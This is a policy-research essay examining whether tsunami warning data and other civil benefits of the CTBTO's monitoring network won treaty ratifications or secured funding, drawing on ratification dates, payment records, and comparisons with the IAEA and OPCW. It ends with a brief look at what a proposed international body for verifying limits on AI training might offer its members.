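Russia's later conduct shows no lasting breach with the CTBTO. In March 2021 the Russian Mission in Vienna (2021) commended the Secretariat's work and noted Zerbo's personal contribution to bringing in more states. The last of Russia's 32 monitoring facilities, a seismic station, began sending data in 2023, according to the CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station installed, sending data*. When Russia withdrew its ratification that autumn, it promised to keep all its stations running and to keep sharing their data, according to Floyd's (2023) *Statement from Dr Robert Floyd*.

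This is evidence of routine cooperation, which is easy for Russia when it has nothing to hide. Cooperating was even easier for Sweden in 2020, because its own radiation authority had announced similar readings before Zerbo did. In 2019 the Russian government both ran the stations and had caused the release, and the CTBTO could not make it send the data.

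## Did civil benefits bring in signatures and ratifications?

Russia kept promising data to the CTBTO in Vienna after withdrawing its ratification, so a government can work with the monitoring network without backing the treaty. The CTBTO has long hoped that such cooperation would lead to membership. In 2015 Lassina Zerbo told Rabesandratana that the organization was "trying to attract more adherence among countries in the developing world". Monitoring nuclear tests was a low priority for these governments, so the civil benefits mattered. Stephen Herzog, who had managed American test-ban projects in Southeast Asia, argued similarly in Pacific Forum's *Strengthening the Nuclear Test Ban in Southeast Asia* that natural disasters give states a reason to build up their monitoring even if they care little about the test ban.

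Governments that support the treaty use the argument too. In September 2025, at a conference on bringing the treaty into force, Malta and Germany said that the world was already benefiting from the IMS (Bjertén 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*). Germany called the network "the smoke detector" and said that its early warnings helped signatories and non-signatories alike. Those warnings are a good reason to fund the network, but they give states little reason to join the treaty, because a state can receive them without signing.

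### Shared goods and private ones

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains this difficulty. If everyone enjoys a good whether or not they contribute to it, each member of a large group is tempted to leave the contributing to others. Olson thought that large groups overcome this mainly through selective incentives, rewards that only contributors receive, such as the cheap insurance an association offers its members. In the 1980s, the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler analysed joint products, where one contribution yields both a shared good and a private good. Under the CTBT, the shared good is a world in which nobody can test a bomb in secret, and the private good is the data that only signatories receive.

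A state that considers only its own interests will join if

v + p > c

where v is the extra security it gets from its own membership, p is the value of the private good and c is the cost of joining. Take an invented example, a small coastal state that would spend $50,000 a year on dues and staff. Its membership would add $5,000 to its own security, and it values the data at $60,000. Whether it joins depends on how much of that $60,000 it can get from outside.

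| What the state can get without joining | Value of what only members get | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | +$15,000 |
| Warnings from other countries' centres, worth $45,000 | $15,000 | −$30,000 |
| All the data | $0 | −$45,000 |

The middle row is the closest to real life, because tsunami centres may pass on warnings based on IMS data to any government. In that case the state stays out, although it would be much better off if all states like it joined. If 100 such states joined and each gave every one of them $5,000 worth of security, each would get $500,000 worth for $50,000. But if the data were free, any one of them could leave while the others stayed, saving $50,000 and losing only $5,000.

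The example also shows why ratification is harder to encourage than signature. Ratifying brings no more data, so p is zero at that step, and the state will ratify only if the security or the political credit is worth the work of passing a law. Civil benefits could still help indirectly, for instance by giving an earthquake institute a reason to lobby its government, but if they attract states at all, they should mainly increase signatures.

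Most states signed the treaty too early for civil benefits to have persuaded them. *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, gives the dates for every state up to April 2012. Of the 22 countries that now have tsunami warning agreements, all but Cuba had signed by July 1998, years before the Commission released any data for disaster warning. Nine states signed between the 2004 tsunami and April 2012, and five more had done so by July 2026. Cuba is the only one of these 14 with a tsunami agreement, although several of the others are islands.

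Many signatories have never obtained the monitoring data. According to the CTBTO, 34 of the 187 had no access to them in August 2025. Some may lack the staff to use the data, but it is hard to argue that these states joined to get them.

### Agreements and ratifications compared

If tsunami data persuaded governments to ratify, at least some should have ratified after arranging to receive them. The table compares the ratification and agreement dates for all 22 countries. Ratification dates up to 2012 come from the State Department fact sheet. Most agreement dates come from the CTBTO's notices, and those for the Philippines and Australia come from Philstar's *RP, Australia sign tsunami warning agreements* (2008). "By the end of 2014" means that Roblin and Kalinowski counted the country among those that had arranged to receive data.

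| Country | Tsunami agreement | Ratification | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | August 2008 | July 1997 | Ratification |
| Australia | September 2008 | July 1998 | Ratification |
| Philippines | September 2008 | February 2001 | Ratification |
| Indonesia | November 2008 | February 2012 | Agreement |
| Thailand | Receiving data by February 2010 | September 2018 | Agreement |
| France | By the end of 2014 | April 1998 | Ratification |
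| Greece | By the end of 2014 | April 1999 | Ratification |
| South Korea | By the end of 2014 | September 1999 | Ratification |
| Türkiye | By the end of 2014 | February 2000 | Ratification |
| Russia | By the end of 2014 | June 2000, revoked 2023 | Ratification |
| Malaysia | By the end of 2014 | January 2008 | Ratification, but test data from 2005 |
| Myanmar | By the end of 2014 | September 2016 | Probably agreement |
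| United States | By the end of 2014 | Never | Agreement |
| Portugal | By April 2019 | June 2000 | Ratification |
| Madagascar | April 2019 | September 2005 | Ratification |
| Italy | 2019 or 2020 | February 1999 | Ratification |
| Chile | December 2020 | July 2000 | Ratification |
| Spain | June 2022 | July 1998 | Ratification |
| Honduras | 2022 to 2024 | October 2003 | Ratification |
| Venezuela | February 2024 | May 2002 | Ratification |
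| Cuba | September 2025 | 2021 | Ratification |
| Peru | December 2025 | November 1997 | Ratification |

The date Myanmar signed its agreement is uncertain because Roblin and Kalinowski also counted Spain, which did not sign its own until 2022. Myanmar had signed by early 2018, when Herzog wrote, but it could have done so after ratifying the test-ban treaty.

Eighteen of the 22 states ratified the treaty before they had a tsunami agreement. Hope of future benefits is an implausible motive for Peru, which waited 28 years for its agreement, or Venezuela, which waited nearly 22, but a more plausible one for Cuba. Cuba joined in 2021, received equipment for its national data centre through a CTBTO pilot project, and signed its tsunami agreement four years later. But it needed only to sign the treaty to qualify for these benefits, so they do not explain why it also ratified.

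The comparison with other states doesn't support the claim either, because it shows no positive correlation. By July 2026, 20 of the 22 countries with agreements (91 per cent) were ratified members, compared with 159 of the other 166 signatories (96 per cent). The two exceptions in the first group are the United States and Russia, whose decisions had nothing to do with tsunamis, so the small difference means little.

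The fact sheet shows 36 ratifications between January 2005 and April 2012, when the CTBTO was promoting tsunami warning most actively. Of these states, only Malaysia and Indonesia were already receiving tsunami data. Eight of the other 34, including Armenia, Burundi and Zambia, have no coastline, so tsunami data could not have interested them. Other civil uses, such as earthquake monitoring or training, might have.

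### Indonesia, Thailand and Myanmar

The three countries that probably had data before they ratified are all in Southeast Asia. The 2004 tsunami did the most damage there, and the CTBTO combined its tsunami work in the region with a campaign for ratification. The CTBTO's February 2010 leaflet, *ASEAN and the commitment to end nuclear testing*, promoted the treaty to the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It described joining a disarmament norm as a political benefit, and new stations, data and training as technical benefits.

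According to the leaflet, five ASEAN members (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam) had national data centres and had repeatedly sent people on the CTBTO's courses. Three of them had ratified the treaty. Three of the five members without data centres (Cambodia, Laos and Singapore) had also ratified. Ten countries are too few to prove much, but the states that used the technical benefits most had not ratified at a higher rate.

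Indonesia offers the best evidence for the claim that civil benefits bring in ratifications. It signed its tsunami warning arrangement with the CTBTO on 10 November 2008 and ratified the treaty a little over three years later. However, its preparations to ratify began before it signed the arrangement. At the signing, the CTBTO noted that Indonesia was one of nine states still holding up the treaty and had recently told the UN that it was making "serious preparations for ratification" (*Signing of tsunami warning arrangement with Indonesia*, 2008). The CTBTO's account of its executive secretary's visit to Indonesia also included an appeal for ratification, which suggests that tsunami cooperation at least gave its officials an opportunity to raise the subject.

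Indonesia's public reason was disarmament. Marty Natalegawa, its ambassador to the UN, said in 2009 that his country wanted to stop the "qualitative development of all nuclear weapons" and wanted the nuclear powers to join first. Minutes of Indonesia's cabinet or parliamentary discussions would be a much better guide to whether the tsunami data mattered, because officials in those discussions had less reason to speak to a foreign audience.

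Thailand told the UN in 2009 that it was taking the necessary steps towards ratification. By February 2010 it was receiving tsunami data, but it did not ratify until September 2018. That delay of more than eight years makes the data a weak explanation for the ratification, particularly since Thailand did not have to ratify to keep receiving it. In *Thailand ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2018), the CTBTO mentioned the tsunami agreement as background. Zerbo said the ratification was significant because it showed Thailand's support for disarmament and meant that all ten ASEAN members had ratified.

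Aung San Suu Kyi, who led Myanmar's new civilian government, deposited the country's ratification in person on 21 September 2016. Zerbo called it a clear signal of support for disarmament and non-proliferation (*Myanmar ratifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2016). An article published by DVB, a Burmese news organization, called it "a largely symbolic gesture", since Myanmar had no nuclear weapons programme, and described it as part of the country's return to international respectability. Myanmar had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the year before, which fits this explanation.

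Swaziland, now called Eswatini, ratified at the same event, though it has no coast and no tsunami agreement. ExchangeMonitor's *CTBT Membership Grows by Two* (2016) notes that the two ratifications followed a ministerial meeting held 20 years after the treaty opened for signature. That meeting explains the shared date better than anything the two countries stood to gain from the data.

### Tonga's reasons

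Tonga is an even clearer case, because the 2022 eruption gave it more reason than almost any other state to want tsunami warnings. It signed and ratified the treaty on the same day, 7 July 2026, according to two United Nations notices.

CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) quotes Tonga's ambassador, Viliami Va'inga Tōnē, as saying that the Pacific "has felt the pain of nuclear testing" and that ratifying was Tonga's contribution to ensuring that nobody suffered this again. The announcement does not mention tsunami warning, earthquakes or any other civil use. Tonga also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the same day, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2026). That treaty has no monitoring network, so data cannot have been the reason Tonga joined it.

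Government statements at ceremonies are weak evidence of why a state joined, because a minister is unlikely to say that the country gave up nuclear testing to get better seismic data. The CTBTO, however, has good reason to publicise a state that joined for the civil benefits. It wrote the announcement and did not mention them, which is stronger evidence that they were not the motive than the ambassador's failure to mention them.

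Diplomacy explains the timing much better. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, visited Tonga in May 2025, met its prime minister that September and met Tōnē in April 2026. In March 2025 he had also asked the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., to help persuade Tonga, Bhutan and Nepal to sign, according to Manila Bulletin's *Marcos to convince 3 countries to sign nuclear test ban treaty*.

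### India

India had an obvious need for tsunami data but did not sign the treaty. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it in September 1996, while 158 states voted in favour, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). India tested nuclear weapons less than two years later. After the 2004 tsunami, it could have obtained the IMS recordings by signing the treaty, without ratifying it.

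Instead, India built its own warning centre in Hyderabad and cooperated with its neighbours through UNESCO. In April 2008 the intergovernmental group that runs the Indian Ocean warning system, the ICG/IOTWS, put India on the team planning an ocean-wide tsunami exercise for 2009. The team also included Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Australia, and the CTBTO was already supplying data to centres in all four countries or was about to. India could therefore work with states that used the data, and receive their warnings, without joining the treaty.

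In the terms of the example, p was small because India had cheap substitutes. But c was far larger than any annual bill, because India would have had to give up the option of further nuclear tests. It was also reluctant to sign before Pakistan. No data feed could plausibly be worth nearly as much as a nuclear-armed government thinks it would lose by giving up testing.

India is therefore an extreme case, and its refusal doesn't show that data fail to attract smaller states. Two of its neighbours, neither of which has nuclear weapons, are a fairer test. Sri Lanka, which the 2004 tsunami hit hard, had signed in 1996 but still had not ratified in April 2012, more than seven years after the disaster. Mauritius, an island state in the same ocean, had not signed by then. Sri Lanka already had the right to the data as a signatory, so its delay in ratifying is to be expected. Mauritius is a more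 awkward case for the CTBTO, because signing would have given it access.

### The nine missing states

The treaty can enter into force only if all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify it, and the civil benefits have had almost no visible effect on those states. In late 2008, 35 of them had ratified. The number was still 35 in August 2025, because Indonesia had ratified but Russia had withdrawn its ratification. The only other Annex 2 states to ratify after the 2004 tsunami were Vietnam in 2006 and Colombia in 2008, and neither has a tsunami agreement.

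Nine were still missing in 2026, according to The Korea Times: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Their stated objections concern security and the behaviour of rivals:

- **Egypt** told the September 2025 conference that ratification could not be separated from universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or from the nuclear powers' duty to disarm.
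- **Israel** said that its decision would depend on the situation in the region and on a robust verification system there. It complained that some of its neighbours had made little progress on their IMS stations and that some stations provided no data.
- **Russia** cited the failure of the United States to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
- **The United States** has not ratified because its Senate voted the treaty down by 51 votes to 48 in 1999.

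Israel is the only one of these four whose decision depends partly on the data, which it wants for detecting nuclear tests. Completing the stations in the Middle East might therefore do more to persuade Israel to ratify than any civil programme. Israel would probably still hold out for changes in the region, which it also named as a condition.

The United States does not have to ratify the treaty to keep the civil benefits of monitoring. Its centres in Hawaii and Alaska already receive IMS data, and it has published recordings from its own hydrophones. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel also have the right to the data without ratifying, because they signed the treaty. The CTBTO cannot press signatories to ratify by withholding data without damaging the verification system it is supposed to prepare.

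### Diplomacy, cost and changes of government

Three other explanations fit the record better. The first is regional diplomacy, which explains much of the timing. The CTBTO invited ASEAN governments to workshops on ratification procedures and national implementation. Malaysia hosted two, in 2003 and 2006, and ratified in January 2008. Governments that have not joined also stand out once most of their region has, as Thailand did when it was the last of ASEAN's ten members yet to ratify. Malaysia's tsunami trial ran over the same years as its workshops, so either could have had some influence on its decision, but the workshops dealt with ratification directly.

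The light burden of joining explains which states ratified. A country without nuclear weapons that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty has already promised never to acquire them, and many also belong to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Tonga's zone, for example, has banned testing since 1985. The test ban adds almost no obligations for such states, and the dues are small. At the UN scale's minimum share of 0.001 per cent, a state would have owed about $1,400 towards the CTBTO's 2025 budget of $139 million. When the burden is that light, a friendly request from a neighbour may be enough to persuade a state to ratify, and the data hardly matter.

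Changes in foreign policy explain some of the other ratifications. Myanmar ratified as its new government sought acceptance abroad. Libya, which had voted against the treaty in 1996, ratified in January 2004, weeks after renouncing its nuclear weapons programme and almost a year before the Indian Ocean tsunami.

Civil benefits may still have played a modest role. Tsunami cooperation gives the CTBTO a reason to meet ministers who would not otherwise think about nuclear tests, and training creates officials who know the organization and may speak up for it. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) mentioned both the tsunami data and the training when Floyd met Thai officials in July 2026. Such contacts could have helped a willing government act sooner, but the dates alone are not enough to tell whether they did.

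The other two countries Floyd raised with Marcos, a head of state from the region, were Nepal and Bhutan. Both lie in the Himalayan earthquake belt, far from any sea. Nepal signed in 1996 and already has the right to all the seismic data, so ratifying would not give it any more. Bhutan had never signed, and signing would give its earthquake scientists access to recordings they cannot now get from Vienna.

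## Did civil benefits protect the budget and the network?

A state signs and ratifies a treaty once, but the CTBTO bills its members every year and needs recordings from their stations every day. Payments and station upkeep therefore show whether support lasts. The United States is the most important case because it pays the largest share of the budget, uses the data in its tsunami centres and has never ratified the treaty.

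### The American arrears of 2002 to 2007

In May 2007 the United States lost its vote in the Commission because it had not paid its bill in full within a year, as signatories must. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the country owed $38 million in contributions going back to 2002. Its annual share was about $23 million, nearly a quarter of the CTBTO's budget.

Only a small part of the debt was withheld in protest. In 2002 the Bush administration, which opposed the treaty, began withholding about $800,000 a year meant for on-site inspections because it doubted that they would work. Over five years that came to $4 million, about a tenth of the debt. Much of the rest came from small budget requests and poor administration. In 2006 the State Department asked Congress for only $14 million. The next year it meant to ask for more but missed the deadline for changing its figures. Congress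 had approved the $14 million, but for unclear reasons the money had not reached Vienna when the US vote lapsed.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether this mattered. Most of the political appointees who dealt with the issue were unconcerned, noting that the United States would keep receiving the data whether it paid or not. Intelligence officials and some civil servants wanted to pay because the CTBTO could put stations in countries such as China and Iran, where the United States had no access. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association added that a station at Yellowknife in Canada had helped confirm that North Korea's test of October 2006 was nuclear.

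In the newspaper's account, nobody on either side mentioned tsunamis. Yet the Pacific warning centre in Hawaii had been receiving IMS data on trial since 2005, and the Commission had made the service permanent six months before the United States lost its vote. The centre belongs to the US weather service, but the State Department pays the US contribution to the CTBTO, so the people who gained most from the tsunami data did not have to find the money for it.

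### Paying without ratifying

The United States later paid much more, although it still had not ratified the treaty. It gave the CTBTO $33 million in fiscal year 2016, and the first Trump administration asked for $31 million for 2018, a cut of about 6 per cent. The same budget proposed cutting contributions to international organizations by 31 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request* reprints the State Department's reasons. The department described the monitoring data as an important supplement to the US Air Force's own test detection, and warned that a weaker network could deprive the country of "an irreplaceable source of nuclear explosion monitoring data".

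The passage does not mention tsunami warning, Fukushima or science. Drafters of budget texts choose the arguments they expect Congress to accept. But the omission is still good evidence, because a department defending funding during deep cuts has every reason to use its most persuasive argument.

Congress took a similar view. Its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2018 barred US funding for the CTBTO, except for the International Monitoring System. The exception protects the network that detects explosions, and tsunami centres and whale researchers benefit because they use the same stations. It does not protect the CTBTO's campaign for ratifications, which civil benefits were supposed to help.

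### Who paid for 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the CTBTO's income fell well short of the contributions it had billed. Its budget for the year was $139.3 million, combining dollar and euro portions at the one-to-one exchange rate it uses for budgeting. By the end of the year it had collected 84.3 per cent of the dollar contributions, down from 95.4 per cent a year earlier, and 83.5 per cent of the euro contributions, down from 93.4 per cent (CTBTO). If it billed for the whole budget, about $22 million was unpaid.

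The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 of the 187 signatories as having paid in full by 31 December 2025 and 20 as having paid in part, including the United States, Mexico and Peru. The other 63, among them Iran, Cuba, Chile and Venezuela, appear on neither list. The United States probably owed most of the unpaid money. Its share of the budget is about 22 per cent, or some $31 million, while the other 82 states that had not paid in full have a combined share of only a few per cent. On those figures, the United States had paid less than half of its bill.

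The financial position was worse in 2026. By 23 August, 95 states had paid in full and 27, including Russia and China, had paid in part, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States was on neither list, and had been on neither in the CTBTO's June figures. A state missing from the August lists may still pay, since some large contributors pay late. China, for example, was not among the full payers on the CTBTO's list of 14 December 2025 but had paid in full by the end of that month.

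If civil benefits persuaded governments to pay, the 22 countries with tsunami warning agreements should pay their dues more reliably than others. They appear to, but half of them belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that nearly all pay anyway, so the table shows OECD and non-OECD countries separately.

| States that paid for 2025 in full | With a tsunami agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
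| OECD members | 9 of 11 (82%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| Other signatories | 6 of 11 (55%) | 64 of 138 (46%) |
| All signatories | 15 of 22 (68%) | 89 of 165 (54%) |

States with agreements paid slightly less often than those without among OECD members, but slightly more often among non-members. The gap among non-members widens if Cuba and Peru, which signed their agreements late in 2025, are counted as having none, because six of the remaining nine states with agreements paid. Nine is a small sample, though, and if each state had only the 46 per cent chance of paying seen in other states, at least six of the nine would still pay about one time in five.

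Region explains who paid in full better than tsunami agreements do. All ten Southeast Asian countries that the CTBTO courted through ASEAN paid in full, including the five without tsunami agreements. None of the five Latin American countries with agreements paid in full, but Argentina, Brazil, Costa Rica and Uruguay did so without one.

Peru fits the claim best. It had paid only part of its 2025 bill when it signed its agreement that December, but had paid its 2026 bill in full by June. Cuba is the counterexample. It signed in September 2025, after the CTBTO had equipped its data centre, but was not listed as having paid in full or in part at the end of that year or in August 2026. American sanctions may make it hard for Cuba to transfer money, so this does not prove that its government was unwilling to pay.

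Payment also has little to do with ratification. Four of the six signatories whose ratification the treaty still needs to enter into force (China, Egypt, Israel and Russia) paid their 2025 contributions in full, while dozens of states that had ratified paid nothing. Israel and Egypt have no tsunami agreements, and both have obvious reasons to want to know about nuclear tests in their region.

### A flat budget and ageing stations

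In late 2025 the Commission decided to keep the budget at the same nominal level for 2026 and 2027. At 3 per cent inflation, a flat budget loses about $4 million of purchasing power in the first year and $8 million in the second. States have been holding the budget down for much longer. The $105 million the CTBTO had in 2005, when its tsunami work began, would be worth roughly $170 million at 2025 prices. In 2025, the year of its largest scientific conference, it had about a fifth less than that to spend. By then it had fewer stations left to build but far more to run and repair.

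Member states provided some extra money by giving up $12.4 million of the CTBTO's $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023, which would normally benefit them. Of the amount they gave up, $9.9 million went to the upkeep of the monitoring network and $2.3 million to training and equipment for member states. The $12.4 million is about what two years of 3 per cent inflation would take from the budget.

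The need is urgent because many stations have passed the end of their planned life. The CTBTO worked on 62 renewal projects in 2025 and finished 13, two of them for noble gas systems. At the rate of the other 11, renewing all 293 certified stations once would take more than 26 years, though not every project replaces a whole station. The organization made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. Its communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5. The CTBTO attributes most of the gap to power cuts and maintenance at particular sites, and without those sites the figure is 99.6 per cent.

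European governments have given the clearest warnings. In its May statement, *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session of Working Group* (2026), the EU expressed concern about the flat budget's effect on upkeep and about the network's growing "technical debt", the backlog of replacements that the CTBTO has put off. It noted a slight improvement in the collection of dues since December but asked the Secretariat for contingency plans in case members still did not pay. In August it again urged states to settle their arrears and said that a high flow of station data remained crucial, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*. Since 2006 the EU has given more than €36 million on top of its members' dues. In the May statement, it argued that states should pay to support verification and the organization's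 finances, and did not mention disaster warning.

#### Indonesia's stations

The auxiliary seismic stations are the best place to look for a link between civil use and upkeep. The treaty makes each host state pay to run and maintain its own stations, so a government that values the recordings has a reason to look after the instruments. Necmioglu and colleagues, who are on UNESCO's tsunami staff, used this reasoning to suggest that tsunami warning could sustain the network.

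Civil benefits do not guarantee that a country's monitoring stations keep running. Indonesia lies in one of the world's most dangerous regions for tsunamis, has received IMS data under an arrangement since 2008, and runs its own warning service. Yet two of its auxiliary stations resumed work only in 2025, and the CTBTO expected to do more on the others in 2026. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help to pay for such repairs in developing countries. In 2025 the CTBTO bought new equipment for stations in Peru and the Philippines, which have tsunami agreements, and in Bangladesh, Djibouti and Morocco, which do not.

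A country with its own dense seismic network may see little need to keep two more stations running for the CTBTO. A poorer country may want the data but lack spare parts. Paperwork can also take a long time. The CTBTO relies on facility agreements with host states to bring in equipment without tax or customs duty, but only 42 of the 89 host states have such an agreement or arrangement in force. Indonesia's agreement entered into force only in 2025, some 17 years after its tsunami arrangement.

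#### The cable at Diego Garcia

The northern hydrophones at Diego Garcia have sent no data for years because their cable is damaged. This is the most obvious gap in the network, and a serious loss for biologists who study whale songs.

To prepare for the repair planned for 2026, the CTBTO inspected a possible ship, awarded the contract in stages and formally requested the mission. Engineers are working on a modular design that would let a crew replace underwater parts in place, but it needs more testing. Such repairs are expensive because they need a specialized ship in a remote ocean.

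A second group of hydrophones south of the island has kept working, so the CTBTO has still been able to listen for explosions in the Indian Ocean. But the southern group cannot replace the northern one for a biologist who needs an unbroken record from the northern side. The delay does not show that states were indifferent to whales, but it suggests that civil users cannot count on the CTBTO to repair an instrument quickly for their sake.

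### Russia after 2023 and the threats to test

When Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, it promised to keep its stations running, and the evidence since then suggests that it has. In the spring of 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators in Dubna and was renewing equipment at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino. Peleduy and Bilibino were among the stations that stopped sending data after the 2019 accident near Nyonoksa. Russia paid its 2025 contribution in full and remains on the CTBTO's list of countries that receive tsunami data.

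Civil benefits could hardly have deterred Russia from revoking its ratification, because a state keeps them all as long as it remains a signatory. Russia's continued cooperation is weak evidence that it values them, because staying also gives it data on other countries' tests, a vote and a say in how the CTBTO spends its money. China also cooperates, though it has never ratified the treaty and has no tsunami warning agreement with the CTBTO. In 2025 the CTBTO certified a new Chinese infrasound station and was renewing seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou.

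The treaty faced a greater danger in late 2025. President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, replied that Russia would test only if the United States did so first, the news agency AP reported. Neither country had carried out its threat by October 2026.

The CTBTO defended itself by citing its ability to detect tests. On 30 October 2025 its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" and noted that it had detected all six declared tests of this century (CTBTO (2025)). He later told Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, that no state would gain from an unrestrained return to testing. These arguments were sensible at the time, since tsunami warning had little bearing on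 a threat of nuclear tests.

Floyd's claim was too strong, however. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks were inconclusive, and that very small explosions could escape detection. The dispute matters for the budget because American officials have justified their payments by the network's ability to detect tests. If they come to believe that it misses the tests that worry them most, that argument would weaken, and no civil use has yet proved able to replace it.

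### The IAEA and the OPCW

Other verification bodies were also short of money in 2026, and their civil programmes differ greatly. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants in some 180 countries to check that they are not making weapons. It also helps developing countries use nuclear technology in medicine, agriculture and industry, a far larger civil programme than anything the CTBTO offers. Promoting peaceful uses has been part of the IAEA's purpose from the start.

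Civil benefits did not prevent arrears at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In June 2026 its head, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a Korea Times article by two former officials, blames late payment by the United States and China, whose combined share is 45 per cent of the budget, or roughly $250 million. One of the two was chief of staff to two IAEA heads, so they write as friends of the agency. They also say that the big Western contributors have held down the budgets of UN bodies since the 1980s, regardless of each body's importance, at first allowing increases only for inflation and later not even that.

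The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) provides some training and assistance but mainly verifies the destruction of chemical weapons. In November 2026 its head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was short about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. She planned to pause operations from 1 December to revise the plans for 2027, as TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of* (2026) also reported. In Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the arms expert Greg Koblentz said the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution by October. The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve.

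| Organization | Civil programme | Money problem | The United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | Tsunami data, radiation data, research, training | About 16% of 2025 dues unpaid at the end of the year | Paid in part for 2025; no 2026 payment listed by 23 August |
| IAEA | Large: medicine, agriculture, industry | Warned in June 2026 that it might fail to meet its legal obligations | Late |
| OPCW | Small: training and assistance | A quarter of the 2026 budget missing in November | Had paid a fifth of its 2026 bill by October |

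The table cannot rank the three bodies because the dates differ. The United States is the common factor. It also owed the UN's regular budget $1.5 billion at the end of September 2025, four fifths of the total members owed, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025). Congress had not stopped funding such bodies altogether. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* provides $1.39 billion for contributions to international organizations. The administration's general attitude to international bodies therefore explains the arrears better than anything the CTBTO did or failed to offer.

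That attitude also prevailed over the argument that the agencies serve US security. Stricker noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that the State Department had credited two of the agencies facing shortages with directly advancing US national security. Test detection helped the CTBTO keep its funding in the 2018 budget, but usefulness to American security was evidently not enough to get every agency paid in 2026.

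### Might support have been lower without the benefits?

Supporters of the civil programme can reply that arrears do not show what governments would have paid without it. For three decades, states have funded an organization whose treaty is not in force, and it still receives most of its money. Perhaps some governments would have stopped paying if their earthquake institutes and tsunami centres had not wanted the data.

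The reply is hard to test because almost every signatory can get the benefits. A comparison with the UN offers little support for it. By 1 December 2025, 145 of the UN's 193 members (75 per cent) had paid that year's dues in full, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Warns Unpaid Dues Near $1.6 Billion, As Budget Cuts Deepen* (2025). A month later, only 104 of the CTBTO's 187 signatories (56 per cent) had done so. The UN offers its members far more, and a small foreign ministry may pay the better-known bill first. Still, if the data had made the CTBTO especially valuable to its members, they would probably have paid it at least as readily as the UN.

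The case that civil benefits protected the budget is weak for the largest contributors. The American debate of 2007 and the budget request for 2018 both focused on nuclear tests. France, Britain, Germany and Japan pay their UN dues as well as their CTBTO dues, so they need no special reason to fund the monitoring network. Internal papers from their finance ministries would be needed to show whether tsunami data ever prevented a cut in contributions.

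The reply is more plausible for small states, but they contribute very little money. A hundred states paying the minimum share would together contribute about $139,000 a year, a thousandth of the budget. Winning them all over would not replace even one per cent of the American contribution, or about $300,000. Civil benefits also cost money, including $2.3 million of the surplus that went to training and equipment. This spending helps verification too, since a state with trained analysts can judge a suspicious event for itself, but it brings in no income.

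Small states can offer places to put instruments. Kiribati and Palau, which paid only part of their small dues for 2025, host stations in a stretch of the Pacific where the CTBTO has few alternatives. A local weather service or earthquake office that uses the recordings has a reason to report a broken sensor, let a repair team in and press customs to release a spare part. In such places, civil benefits could help the network without adding to the budget.

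The Indonesian case is a reason not to assume that civil benefits protect the budget and the network, but it is only one case. The CTBTO could run a much better test with its own records. It could measure how much data each host country's stations delivered before and after the country signed a tsunami agreement, and compare the change with that in neighbouring hosts without one. If stations became more reliable in the countries that signed than in their neighbours, that would be the first solid evidence that civil use keeps the network running.

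## What civil benefits could an AI monitoring body offer?

Several researchers have proposed an international organization to check compliance with limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Like the CTBTO, it might go for years without finding a violation, and it would need its members' money and data throughout. Its advocates might therefore hope civil benefits would keep members interested, although its data would be very different from the IMS's.

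### What the body would collect

Most proposals for monitoring AI focus on training, in which developers create a model by running huge numbers of calculations on specialised chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is harder to hide than the software it produces. The political reason for checking, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same.

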